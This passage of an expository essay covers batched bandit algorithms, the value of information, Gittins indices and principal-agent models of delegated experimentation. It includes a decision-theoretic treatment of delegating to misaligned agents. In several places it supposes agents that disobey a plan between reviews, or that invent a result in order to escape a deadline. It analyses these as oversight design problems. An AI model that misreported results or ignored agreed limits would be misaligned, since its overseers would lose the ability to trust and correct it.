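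Jiang and Ma define "regret inflation" as the regret of a strategy that doesn't know the margin parameter, divided by the lowest regret achievable by one that does, at the margin where this ratio is largest. With continuous revision there is essentially no inflation. With any fixed number of batches, inflation grows as a power of the number of rounds. When there is one feature and rewards change at a bounded rate as it varies, their formula, ignoring constants and logarithms, gives an inflation factor over a million rounds of about 28 for two batches, 4 for three and 2 for four.

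The inflation comes from the timing of the reviews. A schedule that suits an easy problem leaves too long a wait at the wrong moment in a hard one, and vice versa. Adapting the schedule as data come in doesn't solve this, because the agent can't reliably tell from early data which problem it faces.

The penalty for revising in batches disappears, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of batches passes a threshold of order log log T. Well below the threshold, even an agent that knew the margin could not match continuous revision. In a middle range near the threshold, an agent can match continuous revision only if it knows the margin. Jiang and Ma's algorithm fixes its revision dates in advance to minimize the worst inflation across all margins.

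In *Dimension-Adaptive Batched Lipschitz Narrowing Without Knowing the Zooming Dimension*, Feng (2026) found a similar result for a continuous range of arms, where the unknown quantity describes how many arms are close to the best. An algorithm that sets the size of its next batch by counting the regions still in contention needs only about log log T batches. But Jiang and Ma note that no strategy can adapt fully to an unknown degree of smoothness, even with continuous revision.

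### What the principal can keep

These results weaken the case for giving an agent control of its budget merely because a principal can't supervise it continuously. The principal could meet the agent four times in a million rounds, each time reviewing the results with it, agreeing which arms to drop, and setting the number of trials until the next meeting. This keeps most of the statistical gain from adaptivity, apart from constant factors such as the doubling of regret that committing early can cause.

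The theory assumes that the agent follows the plan between meetings. On the five-batch grid, the longest interval lasts about 378,000 rounds. An agent that used an arm worse by 0.1 per round for that whole interval, perhaps one that the principal had already ruled out, would lose about 38,000 in reward. The meeting dates that are best for learning therefore leave long intervals in which disobedience could go unnoticed. But the principal can count trials as often as it likes without changing the plan, and needs the four meetings only for revisions. If the agent wants to explore for longer than its principal does, the principal may need a different limit, such as a sliding deadline that moves later after good results.

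### Incomplete records

How useful a review is depends on the records available to it. In *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can carry only W bits from one batch to the next. They proved that such an agent with K arms needs at least about K/W batches for near-optimal worst-case regret, even if it can choose when each batch ends as it goes.

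The proof uses a hard case in which half of the arms are good and half are worthless. To do well, the agent has to learn which arms are good, and the amount of information it needs is proportional to the number of arms, K. Anything it learns in one batch can affect the next only through the W-bit record, so the number of batches multiplied by W must be at least proportional to K. With 1,000 arms and a 100-bit record, the agent needs at least about ten batches, ignoring constant factors.

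The same counting applies to a principal who writes each new plan from a short report. A report comparing two web pages needs only a few numbers. With thousands of options, a principal who wants few meetings must either have a record of every option or let an agent or a rule with access to the full records propose the plan.

### A changing world

The small number of reviews also depends on average rewards staying the same. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) considers two arms that both give no reward at first. At a random moment, one of them starts giving a reward of 1 per round and continues to the end. An agent that revised continuously could alternate between the arms and notice the change almost at once. A batched agent can't react until the batch ends, and on average it loses reward equal to at least a quarter of the length of the batch in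 which the change falls.

Regret is therefore at least T/(4M), which is 50,000 for a million rounds and five batches. That figure assumes equal batches, which are the best choice here. The five-batch grid in the table has long later batches, so the same calculation gives regret of at least 80,000. The principal would need 250 batches to bring the bound down to 1,000.

A principal who expects occasional changes could add an alarm, fixed in advance, that triggers an extra meeting when recent rewards differ from earlier ones. But the alarm can only detect changes in arms that the agent still tries, so the plan would have to include tests of some arms the agent has dropped, which would use more of the exploration budget.

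### Trials that cannot be undone

All the strategies in this section start by trying every arm, or enough of them to cover the possibilities. This is reasonable when a bad trial loses only one round's reward, but not when a single trial can do lasting harm, because the harm can happen before the budget is first reviewed.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. In their model, each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. It can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. They prove that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*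 (2025) explains the dilemma with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor safely try it.

Plaut and colleagues also show that asking can become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting with no catastrophic risk. Their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking then both approach zero as the horizon grows. The agent asks when it faces a decision it cannot yet make safely, rather than on a fixed schedule. A principal who relies on a few scheduled meetings therefore has to rule out irreversible actions before the first batch begins, or require the agent to ask before taking one.

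## What information is worth, and to whom

A principal who lets an agent set its own exploration budget relies on the agent's judgement of how much there is to gain from learning. Decision theorists call this gain the *value of information*: the rise in a decision-maker's expected utility from being able to choose after learning something. The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined it in 1966 as the difference between what the decision-maker can expect with the information and without it:

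$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

Here a is an act, e is a possible result of the inquiry and u is utility. The first term applies to someone who sees the result before picking the best act, and the second to someone who has to pick straight away.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this difference is never negative. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

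The proof takes a few lines. Let a* be the best act without the information. Whatever the result e turns out to be, the decision-maker can still choose a*, so

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u(a^*)\mid e]$$

When we average both sides over all possible results, the left side becomes the expected utility of deciding with the information, and the right side becomes E[u(a*)], the expected utility of deciding without it. According to Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, the information brings a real gain only if there is some chance of a result after which a* is no longer one of the best acts. A test that could never change the company's choice of page therefore has no value to the company, even if the company learns a lot about visitors from it.

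The theorem is about averages, so true information can still leave you worse off in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, all equally likely. Without a forecast you stay in, because going out is worth only 7 on average. If you learn that it won't rain, you go out, and if it is windy you get 6 instead of 8. But a forecast of whether it will rain still raises your expected utility from 8 to 9.33.

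### What the proof takes for granted

Four premises matter for exploration. The first is that the same utility function guides the choice and measures the outcome. The second is that the decision-maker updates its beliefs by the rules of conditional probability and expects to act on the updated beliefs. The third is that getting the information uses no resources, and the fourth is that getting it changes nothing else, including what other people do.

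An agent that explores usually gives up the reward of the arm it would otherwise have chosen. The theorem is still useful, because the agent can compare the value of the information with the lost reward.

Side effects are harder to deal with, because many real trials use up part of what they test. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Similarly, a visitor who sees a clumsy sign-up page during a trial may never return, and a rival who notices a trial price may match it.

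Coherent updating is a stronger premise than it sounds. Pettigrew describes four equally likely states, which we can picture as the numbers 1 to 4 around a circle. The agent learns only that the state opposite the true one is false. It may then bet on whether the true state is odd or even, winning 4 if it is right and losing 6 if it is wrong. Both neighbours of the true state have the wrong parity, so an agent that simply crosses out the excluded state gives the wrong parity a two-thirds chance. It therefore bets on the wrong parity and loses 6 in every state, whereas it would have declined to bet without the evidence. An agent that understood how the evidence came about would have known that the true state was the one opposite the excluded state.

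### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose a safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 per round. An untried arm has a 0.3 probability of always giving 1, and otherwise always gives 0, so a single trial shows which. The trial's expected reward is 0.3, which is 0.2 less than the safe arm's. But with probability 0.3 it reveals an arm that gives 0.5 more than the safe one, so the information is worth 0.15 on average for each later round.

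Trying the new arm loses 0.05 overall if only one round follows, but gains 0.1 if two follow. An agent with ten rounds to play should try it immediately, which raises its expected total from 5 to 6.15. It should not try the arm for the first time in round nine, because only one round would follow.

Many models have no fixed last round and instead apply a discount factor γ once for each round of delay. The discount factor can represent impatience, or a probability of 1 − γ that each round is the last. All later rounds together are then worth γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the current one, so the trial pays if

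$$0.15 \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.2$$

which means γ above 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 never tries the new arm, even with infinitely many rounds to come.

If its principal has a discount factor of 0.9, that refusal lowers the principal's expected discounted reward by 1.15, even though the two agree on what each outcome is worth in the round when it happens.

### The Gittins index

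With several uncertain arms, the value of trying one depends on what the agent might later learn from the others, which makes the calculation hard. In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins found a large class of problems in which the agent can rate each arm separately. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the idea by comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one. In a bandit, the comparison is between taking a sure reward of λ per round forever and playing the uncertain arm now, with the option to switch to the sure reward at any time. The arm's Gittins index is the λ at which the agent is indifferent.

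For the untried arm above, the index is easy to work out. With probability p the arm pays 1 for ever. Otherwise the agent gets 0 once and λ from then on. Setting the average per-round value of this equal to λ gives

$$\lambda = p + (1-p)\gamma\lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With p = 0.3, the index depends on the discount factor as follows:

| Discount factor | Gittins index of the untried arm |
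|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

An agent that considers only the current round values the arm at its expected reward. A very patient agent values it almost as if it were certain to be good, since a bad result wastes only one round. The gap between the index and 0.30 works like the bonus in UCB, but it comes from the agent's beliefs and discount factor rather than a general formula.

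Scully and Terenin prove that a policy is optimal exactly when it always plays an arm with the highest index. For this to hold, the arms must be independent, so that playing one reveals nothing about the others, and an arm can change only when the agent plays it. The agent also needs correct probabilities for what each arm might do.

The box with the highest index isn't always the one the agent should pick if it could open only one. In one of their examples, an agent already has an offer of 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping only the best prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5. Both are otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one, box 1 would be better, with an expected improvement of 1 against 0.6. But the indices are 12 and 13, so the agent should start with box 2 and open box 1 if box 2 is empty. This earns 11.4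 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order, because an agent that starts with box 1 stops at 14 half the time and never opens box 2.

A principal who shares the agent's beliefs and discount factor could fix the Gittins index in advance as an adaptive rule. In practice, the index is hard to compute for many kinds of arm, and the optimality proof usually fails when arms are correlated. Scully and Terenin show that such rules can still perform well in these cases.

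### Why a rational agent may never find the best arm

Suppose a known arm gives a reward of 0.6 every round. A new arm gives 1 or 0 at random, and the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new arm's index is about 0.70, so the agent tries it. If the first trial fails, the index falls to about 0.50, and the agent returns to the known arm permanently because it learns nothing more about the new one.

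If the new arm's success rate is 0.8, the agent has a 20% chance of abandoning it after the first trial and losing 0.2 per round from then on. Its regret then grows linearly, but quitting is still optimal by the agent's own standard, because at that point it expected further trials to lose more reward than they gained. With a discount factor of 0.99, the index after one failure would still be about 0.70, and the agent would keep trying the new arm.

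Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, describe it as well known that with independent arms and discounted rewards, an optimal strategy always has some chance of settling on an inferior arm. This result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists it as a myth that the Gittins rule leads to incomplete learning in general, citing a 1981 proof that learning is complete without discounting. The abstract of *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) covers a broader class of problems, in some of which complete learning is optimal even with discounting.

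Fudenberg and He (2026) prove in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* that an agent's average loss per round shrinks to zero as it becomes more patient (as its discount factor approaches 1), whatever the true state of the world. Their theorem covers a finite set of actions and outcomes, and it requires a prior that gives reasonable weight to every region of possibilities and doesn't make beliefs about different arms too dependent on each other.

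They show that without that condition, an agent that is sure enough of a wrong theory can explore optimally given its beliefs and never run the trial that would correct it. In their example, arm A always gives a reward of 1/2 and arm B always gives 1, but the agent starts out 90% sure that A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 0. It spreads the other 10% over all the remaining possibilities. Any reward from A other than 1/2 would refute the pessimistic theory, so the agent keeps playing A and waits for one before risking a round on B. None ever comes, and each reward of 1/2 makes the agent more confident that B is worthless, so it plays A forever, however patient it is.

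Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study agents that choose from a continuous range, such as a seller setting a price. Demand is linear in price, with random noise, and the seller knows this but not the intercept or the slope. Under their regularity conditions, a seller with any discount factor below 1 has no chance of learning the true line, and knows this from the start. To learn the slope, the seller has to keep varying the price. Small variations near the price that looks best cost very little profit, but the seller also learns very little from them, and as it grows more confident, the information is no longer worth even that small loss. The price then settles, and many demand curves fit sales at a single price equally well.

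This is consistent with Fudenberg and He, because an agent can earn close to the maximum without knowing the true parameters. But a principal who wants to reuse that knowledge, perhaps to set prices in another market, can't count on an optimal profit-maximiser to produce it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024), which splits the value of an agent's situation into information and opportunity, also points out that optimal learners explore only when they expect it to raise their return. A principal who wants more exploration than that has to reward it in the agent's objective or require it by rule.

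### When information helps the agent and hurts the principal

Everything so far has used one utility function at a time. Now suppose the agent chooses between two options, and the payoffs to agent and principal differ:

| | Agent, state 1 | Principal, state 1 | Agent, state 2 | Principal, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 3 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The two states are equally likely. Without information, option B is worth 0 to the agent on average, so it chooses A and both parties get 1. If the agent learns the state, it chooses B in state 1 and A in state 2. Its expected utility rises from 1 to 2, while the principal's falls from 1 to −0.5. The principal would therefore give up as much as 1.5 in utility to prevent the agent from learning the state, even though the information is free and accurate and the agent uses it perfectly.

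Good's proof fails here because the agent picks the act that maximises its own expected utility, which guarantees nothing about anyone else's. The value of the information to the principal is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[u_P(a_e)\mid e] - \mathbb{E}[u_P(a^*)\mid e]\Big)$$

where u_P is the principal's utility, a* is what the agent would have done without the information and a_e is what it does after result e. Only results that change the agent's choice count. If option B paid the principal 2 in state 1, the same information would raise the principal's expected utility from 1 to 1.5, even though the two would still disagree about how good B is.

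Partial information can be almost as bad. Suppose the agent runs a test that correctly identifies the state with probability q in either state. It chooses B after a favourable result only if q is above 2/3. Just above that threshold, the agent gains almost nothing from the test, while the principal's expected utility drops from 1 to about −0.17. An exploration cap that kept the test's accuracy below 2/3 would protect the principal completely. But a slightly looser cap would give no protection, and the principal has to know the agent's payoffs to find the right one.

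The harm arises only if the agent controls the final choice as well as the exploration. If the agent reported the state truthfully and the principal decided, the principal would choose A in either state and get 1. Good's theorem would then apply to the principal's decision, though the exploration would still use resources.

### Disagreement that leads to more learning

Some disagreement can help the principal. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) considers a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the right policy, which is worth 1 to each, but may start with different beliefs about which one it is. The minister can find out at a personal cost.

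Suppose the president is 90% sure which policy is right, and investigating is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds 0.2. A minister who is also 90% sure expects to gain only 0.1, so doesn't investigate. A minister who thinks the odds are even expects to gain 0.5, so investigates, which raises the president's chance of getting the right policy from 90% to 100%. In a fuller model, the minister also chooses what kind of evidence to gather, and any difference between the minister's beliefs and the president's biases both the evidence and the decision. The best minister is then less sure than the president but leans the same way. Ilinov and colleagues show that a suitable difference in preferences can have the same effect as this difference in beliefs.

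The result depends on the president losing nothing from the investigation. In a bandit, the principal usually loses reward when the agent explores. If the investigation took 0.2 from the president's reward, the uncertain minister would deliver only 0.8, less than the 0.9 available without any investigation. An agent that is more curious than its principal is therefore most useful when exploration loses the principal little reward, for example in a simulator or on old data.

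### Trusting an agent with every decision

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a principal should delegate decisions to an agent whose beliefs and goals are uncertain. In the paper's terms, the principal *values* the agent if, for every possible decision problem, the principal expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing any option itself.

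They start with an agent that has the same utility function and faces the same problems. A theorem from a 2021 paper by Kevin Dorst and colleagues states that the principal values such an agent if and only if it *totally trusts* the agent. Total trust means that for every quantity X and every threshold t,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\right] \ge t$$

where 𝔼_π is the principal's expectation and 𝔼 is the agent's. If the principal learns only that the agent expects X to be at least t, it must then expect at least t too. Someone who plans to learn a fact and update on it coherently totally trusts their later self, so Good's theorem is a special case.

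To apply this to exploration, we can treat a whole exploration plan as one option and let X be the total reward it earns. Suppose the agent forecasts that a test will bring in at least 50 extra sign-ups, but the company knows that tests with such forecasts have brought in 30 on average. Total trust then fails, even though the agent wants exactly what the company wants. To have the same utility function, the agent and the company must also share a horizon and discount factor, because these determine how much the total is worth, so the impatient agent in the earlier example does not have the company's utility function.

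Herrmann and colleagues then let the utility functions differ. They prove that the principal values the agent if and only if the agent strictly prefers one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning the agent's beliefs and goals. This condition is close to perfect alignment, but it allows the principal to start with different beliefs, provided the principal would come to share the agent's ranking after learning what the agent thinks.

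The theorem has several premises:

- Both parties maximise expected utility, and the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals.
- For any two acts and any event, there is a third act that follows one of them if the event happens and the other if it doesn't.
- When the agent is indifferent, the principal thinks it might choose either way.
- Some acts guarantee a particular outcome in every state, and the principal prefers one such outcome to another.

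The argument relies mostly on the premise about combining acts. Suppose that, if the agent had a certain set of beliefs and goals, the principal would prefer A and the agent would prefer B. We can then construct two acts that amount to A and B if the agent has those beliefs and goals, and are identical otherwise. Delegating the choice between these acts is a mistake, so a single such disagreement is enough to produce a decision problem on which delegation backfires.

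An exploration budget usually offers a much narrower set of choices. If the agent may decide only how many visitors to test each page on, nobody can construct the combined acts that the proof needs. The theorem is a strong argument against giving an agent discretion over everything, but it doesn't show that an agent needs near-perfect alignment to run a page test. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which every decision is a bet on rain. The agent is badly underconfident, and the principal would often disagree with its choices after hearing its forecast, yet delegating never does worse than the principal's own choice.

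The assumption that the agent maximises expected utility is also doubtful for neural networks, which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge may have inconsistent or context-dependent preferences. They argue that this makes universal delegation harder to justify, because the requirements are already hard to meet for agents whose reasoning is orderly and transparent.

### Trusting it with some decisions

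A principal who delegates only certain problems can compare expected payoffs directly. In one example from the same paper, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice, the principal, can take the contents or leave with 0. On her own, she opens the box and gets 2 on average. Bob, the agent, first learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared her goals, he would leave the box shut after learning that it doesn't contain 8, and her average would rise to 2.33.

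But Bob's payoff from opening is either 4 higher than Alice's or 3 lower, with equal probability. If it is higher, he always opens the box and she gets 2. If it is lower, he opens it only when he knows the −5 is elsewhere, and she gets 1.83. Delegating therefore gives her 1.92 on average, slightly less than deciding alone. With a smaller bias of 0.9 in either direction, Bob would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned agent, and Alice would get the full 2.33. Her loss from the bias depends on how often it changes a decision and how much each change lowers her payoff.

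Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In a second example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, Bob cares less than proportionally about large sums, and Alice pays him a $50 fee. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate, but by the choices in their own table, Bob earns her only about $23 on average before the fee. Since leaving the box shut would cost her nothing, she should delegate only if the fee is below that amount.

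An agent may also be worth using because it has better options, which Herrmann and colleagues call greater *reach*. In their example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and goals. Alice meets one of three boxes at random and earns 0.67 on average, while Bob may also meet two better boxes and earns 1.9 on average. Alice would gain by paying Bob anything less than 1.23 per box. For exploration, reach could mean trying designs that the principal would never have thought of. The extra options can also do harm if some of them are very bad for the principal, who may know least about those.

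All these calculations depend on the principal's estimate of how well aligned the agent is. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people misjudged how well aligned generative AI is. In the paper's model, such errors distort a user's decision about whether to delegate when the user is tempted to save the effort of studying the problem.

A principal can improve its estimate from experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating "delegate" and "decide myself" as the two arms of a bandit, with rewards measured in the principal's own utility. In their preliminary simulations, UCB converged to the better arm when the rewards did not vary too much. Learning this way requires enough low-stakes decisions to learn from, and an agent that behaves the same way when the stakes rise. For a single decision with serious consequences, the principal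 has to rely on the calculation alone.

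## An agent that wants more exploration than its principal

An agent can know more than its principal about whether a project is promising and still want to spend too long on it. A research team, for example, often has a good idea of its project's chances, but success would also bring the team career benefits that are worth nothing to the company. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) works out how much freedom a principal should give such an agent.

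### A safe task and a risky task

Suppose a company lets an agent divide its working time between an existing product and a new one. The existing product earns a steady s per month. The new product is either good or bad. If it is good, full-time work on it brings in orders at random times, averaging λ per month. If it is bad, no order ever comes, so a single order proves the product is good.

Both sides would choose the new product if they knew it was good, and the existing one if they knew it was bad. They differ in how much they stand to gain. If an order is worth h, the benefit-cost ratio of exploring is

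$$\eta = \frac{\lambda h - s}{s}$$

A ratio of 1 means a good new product is worth twice as much as the existing one, and a ratio of 3 means it is worth four times as much. The agent's ratio, η_A, is higher than the company's, η_P.

The company sees how the agent spends its time and sees every order. It doesn't know θ, the agent's estimate, before work starts, of the probability that the product is good. It can't pay the agent to behave differently, and can only restrict what the agent does.

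### When each side would stop

A good product goes t months without an order with probability e^(−λt), while a bad one always does. After t months of full-time work and no orders, the odds that the product is good have therefore fallen from θ/(1−θ) to

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

To find the belief at which a player should stop, consider one more instant of work at belief p. If the product is bad, the player loses income at rate s. If it is good, the player gains ηs straight away. There is also a chance, at rate λ, of an order that lets the player keep the extra ηs for ever, which is worth ηs/r at a discount rate of r. The player is indifferent when

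$$(1-p)\,s = p\,\eta s\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{r}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{r}{r+(\lambda+r)\eta}$$

A higher ratio means a lower stopping belief, so the agent continues for longer than the company would like. Setting the falling odds equal to the odds at p* gives the stopping time:

$$\tau(\theta) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\cdot\frac{(\lambda+r)\,\eta}{r}\right)$$

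The agent's stopping time and the company's differ only in η. For any prior above both stopping beliefs, a free agent therefore overruns by

$$\frac{\ln(\eta_A/\eta_P)}{\lambda}$$

The overrun doesn't depend on the prior or the discount rate. With r = 0.1, λ = 1 and ratios of 3 and 1, the company would stop once its belief fell to 8.3%, while the agent would continue until its belief fell to 2.9%. The overrun is ln 3, or about 1.1 months. An agent whose prior lies between those two figures would start a project that the company would not.

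### Why the company can't just ask

If the company knew θ, it could calculate the right stopping date and impose it. But if it relies on the agent's report, the agent has a reason to exaggerate. With a prior of 0.2, the agent wants to work for up to 2.1 months, but the company would allow only 1.0. If the agent claims a prior of 0.43, the company's formula gives it 2.1 months.

The company could ignore θ and set one date for everyone. If it considers every prior between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average is 0.5, and the best single date is 2.4 months. That is too long for an agent who knows the product is probably bad, and too short for one who has good reason to think it will succeed.

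### Freedom up to a deadline

Guo shows that, under a condition on the distribution of priors, the best rule without payments is a deadline. Until then, the agent has complete freedom, including to abandon the new product. If no order has arrived by the deadline, the agent has to stop. This rule does better than rationing the agent's time or choosing the stopping date at random.

The deadline follows from the agents it would affect. Suppose it stops everyone with a prior above some θ\*. The company can't tell these agents apart, so it should choose the date that suits their average prior, which is (1 + θ\*)/2 when all priors are equally likely. The deadline is right if an agent with a prior of exactly θ\* would also have chosen that date. Putting both priors into the formula for the stopping time gives

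$$\frac{1+\theta^*}{1-\theta^*}\,\eta_P = \frac{\theta^*}{1-\theta^*}\,\eta_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta^* = \frac{\eta_P}{\eta_A-\eta_P}$$

With ratios of 3 and 1, θ\* is 0.5 and the deadline is about 3.5 months. An agent with a prior of 0.2 stops on its own at 2.1 months, which is 1.1 months later than the company would like. An agent with a prior of 0.9 has to stop at 3.5 months, although the company would have let it continue until 4.6 months if it had known the agent's prior. Agents with priors below 0.75 explore too much, and those with priors above 0.75 explore too little.

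If the agent's ratio is less than twice the company's, the formula puts θ\* above 1, so the company should set no deadline. Any deadline would stop only the most optimistic agents, and their average prior is high enough that the company would rather let them continue past the date when the least optimistic of them would stop. This result is exact only if priors run up to 1. If the highest possible prior is 0.99 and the agent's ratio is 1.5 times the company's, a deadline is still worthwhile, but it affects only agents with priors above 0.97.

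Guo's condition for this rule to be the best is that, for all priors up to θ\*,

$$\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_A-\eta_P} \;\ge\; (3\theta-1) - \frac{f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)}\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

where f is the density of priors. The condition rules out densities that fall too steeply. Suppose the company forbade stopping between months 1 and 2. Some agents who would have stopped soon after month 1 would now stop at month 1, which helps the company, while others would continue until month 2, which hurts it. A ban like this can pay if far more agents belong to the first group. When all priors are equally likely, f′ is zero and the condition always holds.

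### How orders move the deadline

The company can apply the rule without knowing θ. It keeps a running belief that starts at θ\*, falls while the agent works on the new product without getting an order, and jumps to 1 when an order arrives. The agent has to stop when this belief falls to the agent's own stopping belief, which is 2.9% in the example. The belief falls more slowly if the agent spends only part of its time on the new product, so the deadline limits the amount of work rather than the time elapsed.

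In the example, the first order removes the deadline for good. If bad products also win occasional orders, each order only extends it. Suppose good products win one order a month on average and bad ones win one every four months. An order then multiplies the odds that the product is good by 4. It takes ln 4/0.75, or about 1.8 months, without orders to undo that, so each order postpones the deadline by about 1.8 months. This deadline depends on the results, unlike the preset review dates of batched strategies. Guo's example of such a limit is Google Wave, a heavily funded product that Google cancelled in August 2010 after it missed the goal executives had set.

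### How much the freedom is worth

The company's expected gain, as a percentage of what the existing product alone would earn, depends on how far apart the two ratios are. In this table the company's ratio is always 1:

| Agent's ratio | Best single date, no freedom | Full freedom | Freedom up to the best deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.8% | 39.3% | 39.3% (no deadline) |
| 3 | 35.8% | 37.9% | 38.0% (3.5 months) |
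| 10 | 35.8% | 34.5% | 36.5% (2.6 months) |

A company that knew θ would gain 39.5%. With a ratio of 3, full freedom closes more than half of the gap between the best single date and that figure, and adding the deadline gains only about 0.1 percentage points more. Full freedom does not become worse than the single date until the agent's ratio is between six and seven times the company's.

Even the single date is an adaptive rule, since an order cancels it. The extra gain from freedom comes from the agent's private knowledge, which the company could not have written into a rule because the agent would not have reported it truthfully. This is a good reason to give the agent discretion, and it holds even when the agent and the company disagree widely about how much exploration is worth.

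As the agent's ratio grows, the best deadline falls towards 2.4 months, the best single date. Bengt Holmström's work in 1978 and 1984 described a version of this pattern. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), he showed when a principal should let an agent choose freely within a single interval, and that the agent should get more discretion as their preferences become more alike. Guo's deadline creates such an interval of stopping dates.

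### Why the company keeps to the rule

In Guo's model, a company that promises 3.5 months has no reason to cancel the project early or to grant an extension. By month 2.4, agents with priors below 0.25 have stopped. The remaining agents have an average prior of 0.625, for which the company's ideal stopping date is month 2.9. By month 3.5, the average prior of those remaining has risen to 0.75, and the company's ideal stopping date is exactly month 3.5.

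When a pessimistic agent gives up, the company can infer θ from the timing and learns that the agent should have stopped 1.1 months earlier, but by then the time can't be recovered. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, explain that this is why the principal doesn't need the power to bind itself when the agent prefers to delay.

If the agent wants less exploration than the principal, the best rule is a minimum instead of a maximum, and the principal is tempted to break it. Suppose we swap the ratios, so the company's is 3 and the agent's is 1. An agent with a prior of 0.9 would stop at 4.6 months. The company could then infer the prior and would want another 1.1 months of work. If the agent expects the company to order this, it won't reveal its prior by stopping when it wants to. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that, with this bias, the best rule works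 only if the principal can commit to it. *Dynamic Delegation*, co-written by Liang Zhong, describes one source of the bias: each agent works for a single period, while the principal benefits from what it learns in every period.

### When the agent learns in private

Guo's deadline works because the company sees the orders. If the company had to rely on the agent's reports, the agent could remove the deadline by inventing an order, and it would have a reason to. After 3.5 months without an order, an agent that started with a prior of 0.9 still gives the product a 21% chance of being good, well above the 2.9% at which it would choose to stop.

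In *Delegating learning*, Escobar and Zhang (2021) study an agent whose results are private, though this agent wants too little exploration. A principal and an agent start with the same belief about a project. Until someone invests, the agent may privately receive a signal that proves whether the project is good or bad. Investing is irreversible and ends the learning. The agent is optimistic enough to invest immediately, but the principal wants to wait for a good signal.

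If the principal invested as soon as the agent reported a good signal, the agent would report one at once. The principal therefore has to wait before acting on good news, even when the news is true. The wait must also get shorter over time, so that the agent loses little by holding out for real evidence. If τ(t) is the investment date after a good report at time t, the agent is indifferent between lying now and lying a moment later when

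$$(1-p)\,\lambda_0 = r\,\tau'(t)\,\big(pW-(1-p)\big)$$

Here p is the agent's belief, λ₀ is the rate at which a bad project reveals itself, and a good project earns the agent W for every 1 that a bad one loses. The left side is the benefit of waiting, the chance of avoiding a bad investment. The right side is the loss from investing later. The principal keeps that loss small by making τ(t) rise more slowly than time.

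In an example from Escobar and Zhang, learning ends at time 2.4, and the principal then invests unless the agent has reported that the project is bad. By their formula, if the agent reports at the start that the project is good, the principal waits about 1.7 before investing. If that report comes at time 1.2, the wait is about 0.8. If learning can continue until 4.3, the wait after a good report at the start rises to about 2.8. Allowing more time for learning reduces bad investments but delays good ones.

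The best rule takes one of two forms. In one, the principal sets a deadline and invests when it arrives, even if there is no signal. In the other, the principal invests only after good news, however long that takes. Escobar and Zhang suggest that waiting for good news suits a drug regulator, for whom approving a harmful drug is a very serious mistake. A board considering an acquisition that it can partly reverse may do better with a deadline.

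The principal and agent in this model agree on what to do once they know whether the project is good. In an earlier version of the paper, Escobar and Zhang (2019) state that if the principal and agent disagreed even then, the principal could not extract and use any of the agent's private information. Private learning is therefore much more damaging when the agent wants to explore for its own sake than when it is merely too hasty.

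### When the agent can quit

In Guo's model, the company controls whether work continues, but a drug regulator can't force a drug maker to continue a trial. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) models a drug maker that runs a trial with public results, pays more of the cost than the regulator, and is more eager for approval. The drug maker can quit at any time, but only the regulator can approve the drug.

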